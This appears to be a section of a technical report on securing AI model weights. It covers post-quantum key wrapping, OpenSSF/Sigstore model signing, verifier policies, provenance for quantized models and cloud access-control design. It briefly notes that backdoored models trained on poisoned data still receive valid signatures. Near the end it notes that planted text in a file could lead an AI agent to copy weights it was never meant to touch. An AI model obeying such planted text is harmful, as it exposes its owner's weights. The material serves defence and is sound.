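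Where public-key wrapping is unavoidable, CIRG recommends the highest security level the application can support and encourages hybrids, which combine methods with different mathematical foundations. In a hybrid, the program runs an elliptic-curve exchange and ML-KEM, obtains a secret from each, and computes the wrapping key from both secrets, so an attacker has to break both methods.

The group also advises building systems in which an owner can replace an algorithm quickly. The US National Security Agency gave the same advice in a December advisory, stressing that replaceability matters as much as strength, Otto reports. An owner may need to replace an algorithm because new attacks can weaken it. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard, after about 60 hours of work, according to eSecurity Planet.

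Keeping the encryption of model files replaceable takes fairly simple bookkeeping. Each file should carry identifiers for its cipher and wrapping method, and the authentication tag should cover both so that nobody can quietly switch a reader back to a weaker method. The owner also needs an inventory of which wrapping method each stored model uses. With envelope encryption, changing the wrapping method takes little work, because the owner re-wraps only the 32-byte key and leaves the 140 gigabytes of ciphertext alone.

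Changing the key-wrapping algorithm for new files doesn't change how old files are protected. Eisele demonstrates this with a small program that switches from RSA to ML-KEM, after which a file from the previous week still opens with its original RSA key. To move old files to the new algorithm, the owner has to re-wrap every stored data key and then delete the old wrapped copies, including those in backups and earlier versions of the bucket. If a thief took C and the RSA-wrapped E last year, that copy is still protected only by RSA, even if the owner re-wraps the data key or encrypts the model again under a new one.

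## How do signatures show that a model has not been replaced?

Many download services publish a checksum, the hash of a file, so that a server can compare it with the hash of the file it received. This catches a damaged download, but computing a hash requires no secret key, so an attacker who can write to the storage can replace both the model and its checksum.

A checksum works if the server gets it through a channel the attacker can't reach. An owner who both trains and runs a model can write the expected hash into the server's own configuration. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) calls this digest pinning. The owner then has to update the configuration with every new version, and a customer running another company's models has to obtain each new hash safely. A model signature avoids this work because the verifier only has to learn once which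 signer to trust. An attacker with full control of the storage can delete a signature or copy an old one, but can't forge the signer's signature on a different file.

### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

Developers usually split a model's weights into several files, called shards, and add a configuration file that describes the model's structure and a tokenizer that divides text into the fragments the model reads. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if each file is signed separately, someone could mix correctly signed files that don't belong together. Signing all the files as one archive prevents this, but then a small edit to the configuration means signing and distributing the whole archive again.

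OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, signs a list of the files instead. Suppose a company stores a customer-service model in a directory of four files. The signing program hashes each file and writes a manifest listing each file's path and hash. The hashes below are invented and shortened to eight characters.

| Path | SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| config.json | 7c1e09b4 |
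| tokenizer.json | 41b9d7e2 |
| model-1.safetensors | e03a5f18 |
| model-2.safetensors | 95d2c60a |

The program puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, a standard form for claims about software, and signs it. An envelope in the DSSE format holds the statement and signature. A bundle in the format of Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, contains the envelope and what is needed to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate. The bundle is one small file, usually named model.sig, stored next to the model. Signing doesn't change the model's own files, so OMS works with any model format.

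To verify the model, a server checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on its own disk and compares those hashes with the ones in the manifest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, specifies that the signature is valid only if every component matches.

| What someone does to the directory | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|
| Changes one weight in model-2.safetensors | A different hash for that path |
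| Edits config.json | A different hash for that path, although the weights are intact |
| Renames tokenizer.json | A listed path is missing and an unlisted one has appeared |
| Swaps the names of the two shards | Wrong hashes for both paths |
| Edits a file and corrects the manifest to match | The signature no longer fits the manifest |
| Edits a file and signs a new manifest | A valid signature from the wrong signer |

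Red Hat demonstrated signature verification on Granite 3.2, a small IBM language model. After Red Hat signed the model and then deleted its config.json file, verification failed with a signature mismatch.

Signatures need to cover the small files because they also affect what the model does. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) found that the common practice of signing only some of the files, such as the weights, does not protect a model's behaviour from changes to its templates, the text patterns that wrap each request. Signing and verifying the whole release prevents the attack. However, the OMS tool skips files belonging to the version-control system Git, and its users can exclude others. An attacker can change any excluded file without invalidating the signature, so a server should delete excluded files or make sure that nothing loads them.

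### What hashing costs

A signature covers a few kilobytes of manifest, so almost all the computation goes into hashing the weights. Kliukovkin measured the hashing time for 140 gigabytes of files, the size of a model with 70 billion weights. Downloading the files took 2,220 seconds. Hashing them during the download added less than 0.1% to that time, while hashing them afterwards added 53%.

The test machine's disk explains both results. The second pass read about 118 megabytes per second, close to the disk's limit of 131, so the server spent the extra 20 minutes waiting for the disk. The download was slower, at about 63 megabytes per second, and the processor easily kept up with hashing the data as it arrived. A server with fast storage would lose less time to a second pass, but hashing might no longer keep pace with the download.

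In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) found that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the algorithm. Some servers also move weights from storage directly into GPU memory, bypassing any hashing program on the processor. Sentry instead hashes the weights on the GPU, using methods that suit parallel hardware. One is a Merkle tree, which hashes many blocks independently and then combines the results in pairs until a single hash remains. For models, it was up to 269 times faster than the processor-based method. Because the check runs after the weights reach GPU memory, it also catches changes made on the local disk after the download.

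### Keys, certificates and keyless signing

OMS allows three main ways of signing the manifest. One is with a plain key pair, where the owner gives the public key to everyone who needs to verify signatures. This suits a company that trains and serves its own models, and it works on networks with no internet connection. However, the private key stays usable for years, so a thief who copies it can sign any number of models, and the owner may never find out. Keeping the key in a hardware device that signs on request prevents copying, but a thief who controls the machine attached to the device can still use it to sign models.

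A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party. It lets a verifier trust one certificate authority instead of collecting a separate key for each signer, but the signer must still guard a long-lived private key. The verifier also has to obtain the trusted certificate safely. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells customers to download the company's certificate from NGC, the same catalogue that supplies its models. An attacker who controlled all of NGC could replace the model, signature and certificate together, so a careful customer would save the certificate once and keep using that copy.

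Sigstore's keyless signing does use keys, but only briefly:

1. The signing program creates a key pair for a single signature.
2. An engineer signs in with an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. An automated training pipeline uses its workload identity, the short-lived identity given to a running program. Either way, the provider issues an identity token.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that identity and soon expires.
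4. The program signs the manifest and discards the private key.
5. Rekor, a public log to which entries can be added but not removed, records the signature and certificate. It returns a timestamp and a proof that the entry is in the log.
6. The program stores the certificate, timestamp and proof in the bundle.

A server can still rely on the signature months after the certificate expires, because the timestamp shows that the model was signed while the certificate was valid. The proof that the log contains an entry is short because the log's entries form a Merkle tree. With a billion entries, about 30 hashes are enough to recompute the tree's root hash from one entry and confirm that the entry is in the log.

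Keyless signing leaves no old key to steal, but an attacker who takes over the engineer's account or the training pipeline can obtain a genuine certificate. The company can detect this by watching the public log for signatures made under its own identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue insider who signs a model in the company's name. The signature creates a log entry that the company can discover.

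Google, which helped develop the library, makes the stronger claim that the log rules out an attack in which different users receive different models. The log can expose such an attack, but only if somebody checks the entries. Red Hat's *Model Transparency*, the documentation for its version of the signing tool, advises signers to monitor the log and describes an automatic monitor as still in development.

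The undisclosed cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 may also affect signatures, since they probably concern older public-key methods. Red Hat's tool, for example, accepts only elliptic-curve keys from hardware devices. If such a method fails, attackers can forge signatures under a key that servers still trust. Replacing a signature is much easier than repairing old encryption, because a new signature protects every later check, while re-encrypting a model doesn't protect copies already stolen. Before forgery becomes practical, the owner has to verify each stored model, sign its manifest with a newer method and make servers reject the old one.

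### What the verifier has to fix in advance

Anyone with a Google account can sign a doctored model through Sigstore, and the signature will be mathematically valid and properly logged. The signing tool therefore has a default method for signing but none for verifying, and whoever sets up a server has to specify whose signature to accept.

IBM's *Signature verification* gives a working policy for the company's Granite models. The verifier requires the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com and requires that IBM's own sign-in service issued the identity token. If the policy specified only the e-mail address, an attacker could look for another accepted provider that would issue a token containing it.

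An automated pipeline can sign under an identity more specific than a person's. On GitHub, the identity names the organisation, the repository, the workflow file and the branch. An engineer who signs with an e-mail identity can sign any file from any laptop, while a workflow identity ties the signature to one script that colleagues can review. The protection then depends on who can change that script or make it sign a file from somewhere else.

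The policy also has to specify the model, because a company may sign its production model and a weak test model with the same identity. An attacker with write access could then copy the test model and its genuine signature into the production directory. Kliukovkin therefore proposes checking the model's name and, where available, its version as well as the signer. Old releases keep their valid signatures, so a policy that doesn't specify a version would accept an old release with a known flaw.

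All these values belong in the server's configuration, where someone who can write to the model's storage can't change them. CryptoTensors gets this wrong, because its loader finds the signing key through the model file's own header. The server also has to treat a missing signature as a failure, since an attacker who can't forge one can delete it. In Kliukovkin's design, a crashed verifier or an unreachable trust service also blocks startup. Blocking startup lets someone with access to the storage stop new servers from starting, but they could usually do that anyway by deleting the model.

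### What a public log reveals

Signing through Sigstore permanently records the signer's identity and the time of signing in a public log, though it does not upload the weights. A workflow identity can include the name of a repository and a branch, so an unannounced product's code name might appear in the log months before its launch. Regular entries from one pipeline would give competitors a rough release schedule. Someone with a leaked copy of the whole model, such as a buyer of stolen weights, can also rebuild the manifest and use the logged signature to confirm that the files are genuine.

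A company with private models can sign them with ordinary keys or certificates, or run a private Sigstore service with its own log. A private log keeps the information inside the company, but outsiders can no longer check it. An insider who administers both the signing pipeline and the log could sign a model and then hide the entry. This is harder if different people administer the two systems, or if another department regularly saves a copy of the log's top hash. If the company publishes the model anyway, the public log reveals little beyond the time of signing and the names in the signing identity.

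### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in NGC since March 2025. The library that most users need to sign and verify models reached version 1.0 on 4 April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). The signing format became a formal specification that June (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). IBM followed on 2 October with its Granite 4.0 models (Crouse, *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*, 2025), each of which comes with a signature file (Soule and Bergmann, *IBM Granite 4.0*).

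The tools are less mature than these releases suggest. IBM's instructions describe model signing as experimental. Sigstore's library *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released on 10 October, still carried an "alpha" label, and Red Hat was offering its own version as a technology preview in April 2026, according to the package index PyPI (2026).

Model hubs, the websites where developers share models, have been slower to adopt signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Google's hub Kaggle that signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity. This spares authors from learning anything new. But the hub issues the identity token, so an attacker who took over the hub could sign in any author's name. The Coalition for Secure AI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model holds only when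 the producer signs before uploading, under an identity the distributor doesn't control.

Users of Hugging Face, the hub that hosts IBM's signed files, can sign commits (recorded changes to a repository) with GPG, an older signing tool. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) announced in June that automated pipelines can publish models by proving their workload identity, without a stored password. This makes upload access harder to steal, but it does not give downloaders a signature to check. The security features listed in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* in mid-2026 include signed commits and several malware scanners, but not OMS.

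Signature checking lags behind signing, and Kliukovkin found in July 2026 that enforcement was still manual on the servers that load models. NVIDIA's serving software, for example, automatically checks the checksums of downloaded files, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* gives customers a separate, manual procedure of several commands for verifying the signature. KServe, a widely used open-source platform for serving models, had only a proposal, written by Kliukovkin and still under review, to verify signatures as it downloads a model.

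An add-on for Kubernetes, which many companies use to start and manage programs on a cluster of machines, comes closer to automatic enforcement. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes how the add-on lets the serving program start only if the model passes verification. The add-on was an early version when Sigstore introduced it, and it checks only programs that carry a particular label when they start. If someone forgets the label, the program serves an unverified model without an error, so a company would need another rule to reject unlabelled model servers.

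### Signed files that are still dangerous

A valid signature is no evidence that a model is safe. Google argues for signing on the assumption that the training infrastructure is trustworthy. If an attacker has poisoned the training data or changed the training code, the pipeline will sign the backdoored model like any other. The SolarWinds attack on ordinary software followed this pattern. Pearcy (2025) recalls in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* that the backdoored SolarWinds libraries went unnoticed for months, partly because they carried a valid signature.

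If a company signs a model only when publishing it, an insider can alter the model between training and publication, and the signature will cover the altered version. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and again on publication.

Some model files can run malicious code on the machine that loads them. Pickle, Python's traditional format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding them. One instruction calls a function, and whoever creates the file can choose a function that runs commands on the computer. These commands run while the file is loading and can use any credentials that the serving program holds for other models. A signature doesn't prevent this. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that a signed commit guarantees a file's origin but not its safety.

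Safetensors files contain no program code, so they remove this danger from the weights. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that attackers can run code through Lambda layers in Keras, another machine-learning library, as well as through pickle files. A directory of Safetensors files may also include Python scripts that the loader will run if its settings allow it. A sensible policy accepts only Safetensors weights and refuses scripts from the model directory, whoever signed them. The weights can still carry a backdoor, which no file format prevents.

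Scanners look for known dangers in a file, such as a pickle instruction that opens a network connection, whereas signatures show whether the file has changed since it was signed. Scanners miss some dangerous files and flag some harmless ones. JFrog, which sells a scanner, describes a harmless test file that other scanners on Hugging Face flagged as unsafe. Scanners for malicious code also can't determine how a model's weights will make it behave. The two methods work best when the owner scans a model, signs the version that passed, and has each server verify that it is loading that version.

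### Provenance records

A provenance record is a signed account of how a model was made. The most widely used framework is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which was developed for ordinary software. Its records identify the build system, the instructions and settings it used, and the hashes of the inputs, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). For a model, the inputs would include the training data, the training code and any earlier model it builds on.

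Such records are most useful after something goes wrong. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, a company can search its records for every model trained on it and withdraw those models. Without records, it has to rely on its engineers' memories. A server can also use the records to enforce rules, for example by refusing any model that didn't come from the company's own training system.

A provenance record is a claim by its signer, so a record that an engineer can edit by hand is only as reliable as the engineer. A record is much stronger evidence if the training system produces it automatically and the people running the job can't change it. OMS does not yet provide such records. Its format can include provenance details, but the signatures in use today mainly cover file names and hashes. Sharif has drafted a proposal for the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, that would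 link signed records from the training data through to the model's answers.

The lack of provenance is most obvious with quantized models. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, often about four instead of sixteen, so that a model fits on cheaper hardware. This produces a new file with a new hash, which the original developer's signature doesn't cover. The converter, often an unrelated volunteer, can sign the new file, but Liu and Tsai (2026) explain in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that this signature proves only who converted the file, not that it faithfully represents the original. A dishonest converter could also sign a backdoored version.

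Liu and Tsai asked whether an outsider could repeat the conversion and compare the results. They examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a common format for quantized models, and could assess 198. None of those recorded everything needed to reproduce its file exactly. All of them omitted the build environment, meaning the conversion program's compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings, and GGUF has no field for it.

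These settings matter because some compilers merge a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds the result once instead of twice. The small difference can change the scaling factor the program selects for a block of weights, and therefore the stored bytes. Two legitimate conversions of the same model can thus have different hashes, so a mismatch does not prove tampering.

The problem looks solvable. Liu and Tsai studied four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs, but could not reproduce any of the files in the most popular four-bit format from the published information alone. After they worked out the missing arithmetic setting and, for some models, the number of bits used for each part, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on the most common type of processor. One compiler setting also produced identical files on every platform they tested, and reduced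 quality by about 0.06% on a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. llama.cpp, the main conversion program, does not use this setting by default.

An owner that quantizes its own model can avoid most of this by doing so inside the same controlled pipeline and signing the file that the servers will load. A company that downloads someone else's quantized model has to trust the converter as well as the developer. NVIDIA's catalogue raises a similar issue for unquantized models, since it includes Meta's Llama 3.1 under NVIDIA's signature. A customer can use that signature to confirm that it has the copy NVIDIA published, but has to rely on NVIDIA's checks before signing for assurance that the copy matches what Meta trained.

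## How do identity and access policies decide who may read, replace or load a model?

A signature lets a server reject a replaced model, but it does not stop anyone from copying or deleting the files. To prevent that, storage and key services apply access policies, which are rules that determine whether a given program or person may perform a given action. These rules work only if the service can verify who is making the request, and a program's identity is harder to verify than that of a person with a password and a phone.

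### One request for a weight file

Suppose a company keeps version 7 of a customer-service model in an AWS bucket. The storage service encrypts the files using a wrapping key that the company manages in AWS's key service. An inference server, the program that runs the model for users, has just started on a rented AWS machine and needs to load the weights.

The program gets its identity through SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identity, and SPIRE, software that implements it. Steps 1 to 4 follow SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*.

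1. A small SPIRE program on the machine, the agent, obtains a document in which AWS identifies the machine. It sends the document to the company's identity server, which checks it with AWS and gives the agent an identity.
2. The identity server sends the agent a list of the programs it may vouch for on this machine, with the properties that distinguish each one, such as its user account and file path.
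3. The inference server asks the agent for an identity, without giving a name or a secret. The agent finds out from the operating system which process is calling and compares that process with the list.
4. If the process matches an entry, the agent gives it a private key and a certificate for a name such as "prod/support-model/server". The certificate lasts one hour by default, according to Identra's *What is SPIFFE?*, and SPIRE renews it automatically.
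5. The inference server presents the certificate to AWS and receives a temporary credential for a role, which is a named set of permissions.
6. It signs its request for the weight file with that credential. The storage service verifies the signature, and AWS evaluates the policies that apply.
7. The storage service asks the key service to unwrap the file's data key. AWS treats this as a request from the inference server, so the server needs permission to use the key as well as to read the file.
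8. The storage service decrypts the file and sends it.

NIST's decision and enforcement points appear several times along this path.

| What the inference server wants | What decides | What enforces the decision |
|---|---|---|
| An identity | Identity server and agent | Agent, by withholding the certificate |
| A temporary credential | AWS's credential service | The same service, by withholding the credential |
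| The weight file | AWS's policy evaluation | Storage service |
| The data key | AWS's policy evaluation, including the key's own policy | Key service |

Rose and colleagues say the policy administrator creates session credentials, so AWS's credential service fills that role here. They also expect the policy engine to log each decision. According to AWS, its log service, CloudTrail, records each use of the key, and the entry normally includes the file's name. But if the customer turns on Bucket Keys, a feature that reduces key-service charges by up to 99%, the entry includes only the bucket's name. A model has perhaps a few dozen files and a server reads each one once, so the saving is tiny and the owner of a weights bucket should leave the feature off. The owner also has to turn on logging of individual file reads, which CloudTrail doesn't record by default.

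Short-lived credentials give only limited protection against theft. In Kliukovkin's test, 140 gigabytes took 37 minutes to download, so a thief who copies a fresh one-hour credential from the server's memory has time to download the whole model. Once the credential expires, the thief can't use it to download later versions.

### How AWS combines policies

Several policies usually apply to one request. The organisation may set limits for all its accounts, the role has its own policy, and the bucket has another. AWS (2025) sets out how its software combines them. For a request within one account, the main logic is:

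```
allowed = no policy explicitly denies the request
          AND the organisation's limits allow it
          AND (the role's policy allows it OR the bucket's policy allows it)
          AND any further limits on the role or session allow it
```

Access is denied by default to everyone except the account's root user, the login with full access that comes with the account. Any further limits must usually allow a request too, but there are exceptions. For example, a bucket policy that grants access directly to one session of a role can allow that access even if those limits don't grant it.

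When the bucket and the requester are in the same AWS account, permission from either the bucket policy or the requester's own role is enough to read the weights, according to AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account*. Even if the bucket policy lists only the inference server, a data analyst whose role allows reading every bucket in the account can read the weights too. If the bucket is in a different account from the analyst, both policies have to allow the request, which is a good reason to give the weights an account of their own.

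Within one account, the owner can close the gap with an explicit denial, such as a rule that denies reads to everyone except the inference server. An applicable denial overrides every policy that allows the request, so a permission added later by mistake cannot undo it. Anyone who can edit the policy containing the denial can still remove it, so permission to change policies needs as much protection as permission to read weights.

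Keys follow a stricter rule, because the key's own policy has to allow access even when the role's policy already does. However, the default policy on a customer-managed key admits every identity in the account whose own policy permits the operation, according to AWS re:Post's *Why can S3 access the KMS key resource under my account*. A company that wants the key to be a separate barrier has to replace that default with a policy that names the inference server. The key that AWS creates automatically for a bucket is no barrier within the account, because any identity there can use it through the storage service.

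### Stored keys and workload identity

The older way to identify a program is to store an access key, a long-lived secret, in its configuration. These keys end up in source code, logs and backups, and engineers hesitate to replace them because they don't know what might stop working.

Datadog (2025), which sells cloud monitoring, found access keys more than a year old on 59% of AWS user accounts and 55% of Google Cloud service accounts, the accounts that programs use. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* shows that the share of accounts with keys over three years old rose from 20% to 30% at AWS and from about 17% to 29% at Google between 2023 and 2026. At Microsoft, it fell from a peak of about 17% in 2024 to about 13%.

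With workload identity, the platform that runs a program supplies evidence of the program's identity, so the program has no permanent secret to leak. AWS can also attach a role to a machine, which is simpler than running SPIRE, but this authorises every application on the machine, as AWS's *How to use KMS and IAM to enable independent security controls* notes. SPIRE can distinguish a model server from a logging tool on the same machine.

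That distinction holds only while the machine is not compromised. SPIFFE relies on programs being isolated well enough that one can't steal another's credentials, but it doesn't provide that isolation. An attacker who controls the operating system can impersonate any program on the agent's list. The identity server sends each agent only the entries for its own machine, so running inference servers on dedicated machines keeps an attacker on another machine from obtaining their identity. SPIFFE also recommends certificates over tokens, its alternative format, because someone who intercepts a token can reuse it, whereas a certificate is useless without its private key, which is never sent over the network.

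Programs outside a cloud can use federation, in which the cloud accepts an identity from another system. In Google Cloud's *Workload Identity Federation*, a program sends a credential from a service such as AWS or GitHub to Google's token service, which verifies it and returns a short-lived token. The owner can set a condition that the incoming identity must meet. Anyone can obtain a genuine credential from a public service such as GitHub, so the condition should accept only the company's own repository and release branch. Google also recommends a separate pool of outside identities for each environment, such as testing and production.

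### Different administrators for storage and keys

On AWS, reading an encrypted model normally requires permission both to read the bucket and to use the key. Someone who can use the key but can't reach the bucket could still decrypt the files if they found a copy elsewhere along with the wrapped data keys. If one administrator controls both the bucket and the key, a single stolen login or careless change is enough to expose the weights. AWS therefore recommends three roles: one that manages the bucket, one that manages the key, and one that uses both but manages neither. If the storage team then opens the bucket to the wrong people by mistake, those people still can't decrypt the files.

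Such mistakes are easy to make, and AWS's own sample policy for the storage administrator contains one. The policy is meant to prevent the administrator from reading, writing or deleting files, but its deny rule names only the bucket, not the files in it, so the rule does not apply to requests for files. The administrator could therefore delete the weights, but still could not read them, because the encryption key's policy does not list the administrator.

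Storage access alone is therefore enough to destroy a model, and often to replace it. A storage administrator could remove the rule that requires the company's key and upload a different model under the provider's default encryption. The inference server could read the new files and would not detect the change unless it verified a signature. A key administrator can make the model unusable by disabling or destroying the key. They can also edit the key's policy to let someone else decrypt, so the separation between key and storage access fails if a key administrator works with someone who can read the bucket.

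Google Cloud's different approach undermines this separation. According to Google Cloud, when a customer-managed key is used, a Google service account called the service agent decrypts each file for anyone who has permission to read it, even if they have no permission to use the key. A mistake by the storage team therefore exposes the weights, and the key mainly lets the owner cut off everyone at once. A company that wants two independent barriers can use client-side encryption, which requires each reader to request the data key from the key service.

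Google Cloud's *Separation of duties* describes keeping keys either in the same project as the data, which is easy to set up, or in a dedicated project whose administrators can't enter the data projects. Google rates the dedicated, centrally managed version as highly complex to set up and warns of delays for developers unless the company automates it. The extra work seems worthwhile for a handful of valuable models, since the company sets up the project once and rarely changes it. Google's standard key-administrator role doesn't allow encrypting or decrypting, and its monitoring service can flag anyone who has permission both to manage a key and to encrypt or decrypt with it.

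### Five programs and two administrators

A company can divide these permissions among several roles in a release pipeline. For example, the trainer encrypts the weights before upload and puts each candidate version in a staging bucket. The signer scans each candidate and signs it. The registry copies signed candidates to the production bucket and lists them, the deployer starts inference servers, and people administer the policies.

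| Identity | Write | Read | Sign | Unwrap data keys | Change policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | New checkpoints and candidates | Own checkpoints | No | Own checkpoints | No |
| Signer | Signature files | Candidates | Yes | Candidates | No |
| Registry | New production versions and catalogue entries | Encrypted candidates and signatures | No | No | No |
| Deployer | No | Catalogue only | No | No | No |
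| Inference server | No | Approved production version | No | Approved production version | No |
| Storage administrator | No | No | No | No | Storage only |
| Key administrator | No | No | No | No | Keys only |

The registry handles every production model but can't read any of them, because moving a file doesn't require decrypting it. An attacker who takes over the registry could still offer an old signed version to any server that doesn't check the version number. An attacker in the inference server can steal the current model but can't alter the stored copy. An attacker in the trainer can't sign models, but a backdoor planted there may pass the signer's scan and get a genuine signature. The signer is the most dangerous identity for an attacker to take over, because it can both read candidate models and approve a tampered one. The signer should run on its own machine and accept jobs only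 from the pipeline.

The permissions in the deployer's row are riskier than they look because they let the deployer start programs. If it can start any program under the inference server's identity, an attacker can use it to run one that reads the weights and sends them elsewhere. Cloud providers make acting as another identity a separate permission. Google Cloud advises customers to make sure that everyone who deploys programs has been explicitly granted this permission, because a legacy setting in some older organisations skips the check. The company should also let the deployer start only server programs that the company has reviewed and signed.

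### Roles, attributes and a sample policy

The table is an example of role-based access control, which gives permissions to each job. Roles are easy to review, but a company with ten models, three environments and these five programs would need 150 of them to separate every combination. Attribute-based access control compares properties of the requester, the file and the situation, so a single rule can let each server read only the model whose label matches its own. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* (2026), a proposed framework for defence and infrastructure, recommends attribute-based rules to protect against insiders, along with access logs and regular reviews of privileges.

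*Zero Trust for AI Systems* also says that one of the main reasons older security designs fail is that running AI programs have no verifiable identity, which both kinds of rule require.

In plain pseudocode, a policy for the customer-service model could look like this:

```
allow read_file, unwrap_key when
    workload.name = "prod/support-model/server"
    and workload.environment = "production"
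    and file.model = "support-model"
    and file.version = 7
    and now < workload.start_time + 60 minutes

deny read_file, unwrap_key when
    file.model = "support-model"
    and file.version in {5, 6}

otherwise deny
```

The time condition works because an inference server reads its weights only when it starts. An hour is long enough for a 37-minute download. An intruder who takes over the server a week later can't fetch another copy from storage and has to extract the weights from memory. The platform has to supply the start time, because a compromised server could report a false one. If the cloud's policy language has no attribute for start time, the deployment system can grant access each time the server starts and set a fixed expiry time.

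The rule against versions 5 and 6 protects them from other policies that grant too much access. The company's policy allows only version 7, but if another policy lets a research role read every version of every model, the explicit denial still blocks the two withdrawn ones.

Attribute-based rules give some control over access to whoever sets the attributes. An engineer who can relabel a file as version 7 can make servers load it without changing the policy. Loose matching is another danger, and an exact comparison is safer. One example in Google's federation guide labels a machine "prod" if its AWS identifier contains the text ":instance-profile/Production", so a profile called "ProductionSandbox" would also pass.

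### What goes wrong in practice

Cloud platforms often create a default identity for programs, so that they work without setup. On Google Cloud, this default service account automatically receives the Editor role on its project unless the customer disables the grant, according to Google Cloud's *Restrict IAM service account usage*. Every program that runs under the account can then create and delete resources in most of Google's services. Google Cloud has blocked both the automatic grant and the creation of long-lived service account keys in all organisations created since 3 May 2024, but older organisations may still have the old defaults.

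Inheritance causes a similar problem. A role granted on a whole project applies to every bucket in it, including buckets created later. An analyst who received project-wide read access for sales reports can then read the weights that another team uploads next year, even though nobody decided to allow it. The bucket's own list of permissions may not show the analyst's name. Keeping the weights in a separate project avoids this, unless the role was granted above the project level.

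Measurements suggest that excess permissions are common. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) compared the permissions that developers had granted to 789 serverless applications, small programs that a cloud runs on demand, with those the programs needed. It found excess permissions in 47.7% of them. In 18.8%, the excess included permissions that an attacker could use to gain further privileges. These applications were not model servers, which may have higher or lower rates. About half of the applications had no excess permissions, so tight permissions are achievable.

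Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) reports that 18% of organisations had overprivileged roles that AWS's AI services could use. It also found that 73% of roles for SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning platform, were inactive, as were 70% of roles for agents on Bedrock, AWS's service for running models. Tenable sells tools for finding such problems. Deleting an unused role is about the easiest improvement to make, since no program depends on it. In a survey described in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity Security* (2025), 31% of organisations that had suffered a cloud breach named excess permissions as a cause.

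A notebook, an interactive document in which researchers write and run code, usually runs under a service account, and anyone who can open and run it can use that account's permissions. If the trainer uses the same account, every researcher who can run the notebook can read and overwrite checkpoints, whatever their personal permissions are, and so can any software package they install there. A notebook should have its own identity, with read access to the models its project needs and no write access to release candidates.

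AI agents, programs in which a model chooses and carries out actions, make this problem worse. An agent that works under an engineer's login can do everything the engineer can, and the log attributes its actions to the engineer. Text in a file that the agent reads could cause it to copy weights that the engineer never meant it to touch. Having the agent use its platform's identity instead is not necessarily better. CrewAI, a platform for building agents, can connect to Google's Vertex AI with a short-lived token instead of a stored key. But the token's scope is the customer's organisation, so unless the customer adds finer distinctions, Google's policies apply equally to an agent that writes reports and one that manages models. A safer arrangement gives each agent its own identity and allows an action only if both the agent and the person it works for have permission.

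### Two-person approval, emergencies and daily research

Dividing administration between people prevents any one of them from exposing the weights alone, at least by ordinary means. Two-person approval applies the same safeguard to individual actions. RAND includes two-person approval at SL3 and above.

Suppose an engineer wants to let a new program unwrap the model's data keys. The engineer submits the exact change to the policy, a colleague from another team reviews it, and a deployment system applies it. Neither person can change the policy directly. The approval has to cover a hash of the text, or the engineer could alter the change after the colleague approves it. The scheme also depends on the deployment system's administrator, who may be able to skip the approval step.

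This procedure suits rare and serious actions, such as changing who can read the weights, signing a release, destroying a key or copying readable weights out of the system. It doesn't suit server starts, which may happen hundreds of times a day. Instead, two people can approve version 7 once, and the policy then admits any number of servers that meet its conditions. Asking for approval too often is also a security risk, because reviewers who see fifty routine requests a day stop reading them.

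An emergency account lets someone act when the normal route fails, for example because the identity server is down or a faulty deny rule has locked everyone out. Running servers keep their weights in memory and can carry on, but new ones can't start once their machines' certificates have expired. Emergency accounts attract attackers because these accounts bypass the usual checks. A company can split the login between two people, alert the whole security team whenever anyone uses it, and replace the credentials afterwards. It can also limit the account's permissions, because restoring a service usually means repairing a policy or starting a known version of the model, and neither requires a person to download readable weights. Every AWS customer has an emergency account in the root user, even if they haven't planned for one, so the root user needs the same protection.

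Researchers bear most of the burden of these controls. If 50 researchers each request access twice a day and wait ten minutes each time, the company loses almost 17 working hours daily. Researchers facing such delays make private copies of the weights, and no policy covers those copies. Some of RAND's experts insisted on limiting access to a number of people in the low tens, which would shut out most of a large research group.

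Many researchers need to run a model or inspect its internal calculations but don't need its files on their own computers. A company can let them submit jobs to a research cluster, where each job reads the weights under its own identity and returns only the results to the researcher. Access ends when the job does, and individual runs don't need approval. The researcher's code still handles readable weights, so the company has to limit how much data each job can return in case a dishonest researcher hides pieces of the weights in the output. When researchers do need the files, a reasonable compromise is to approve access to one model for the length of one project and exempt smaller or already public models.

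## How can a server run a model that is stored encrypted?

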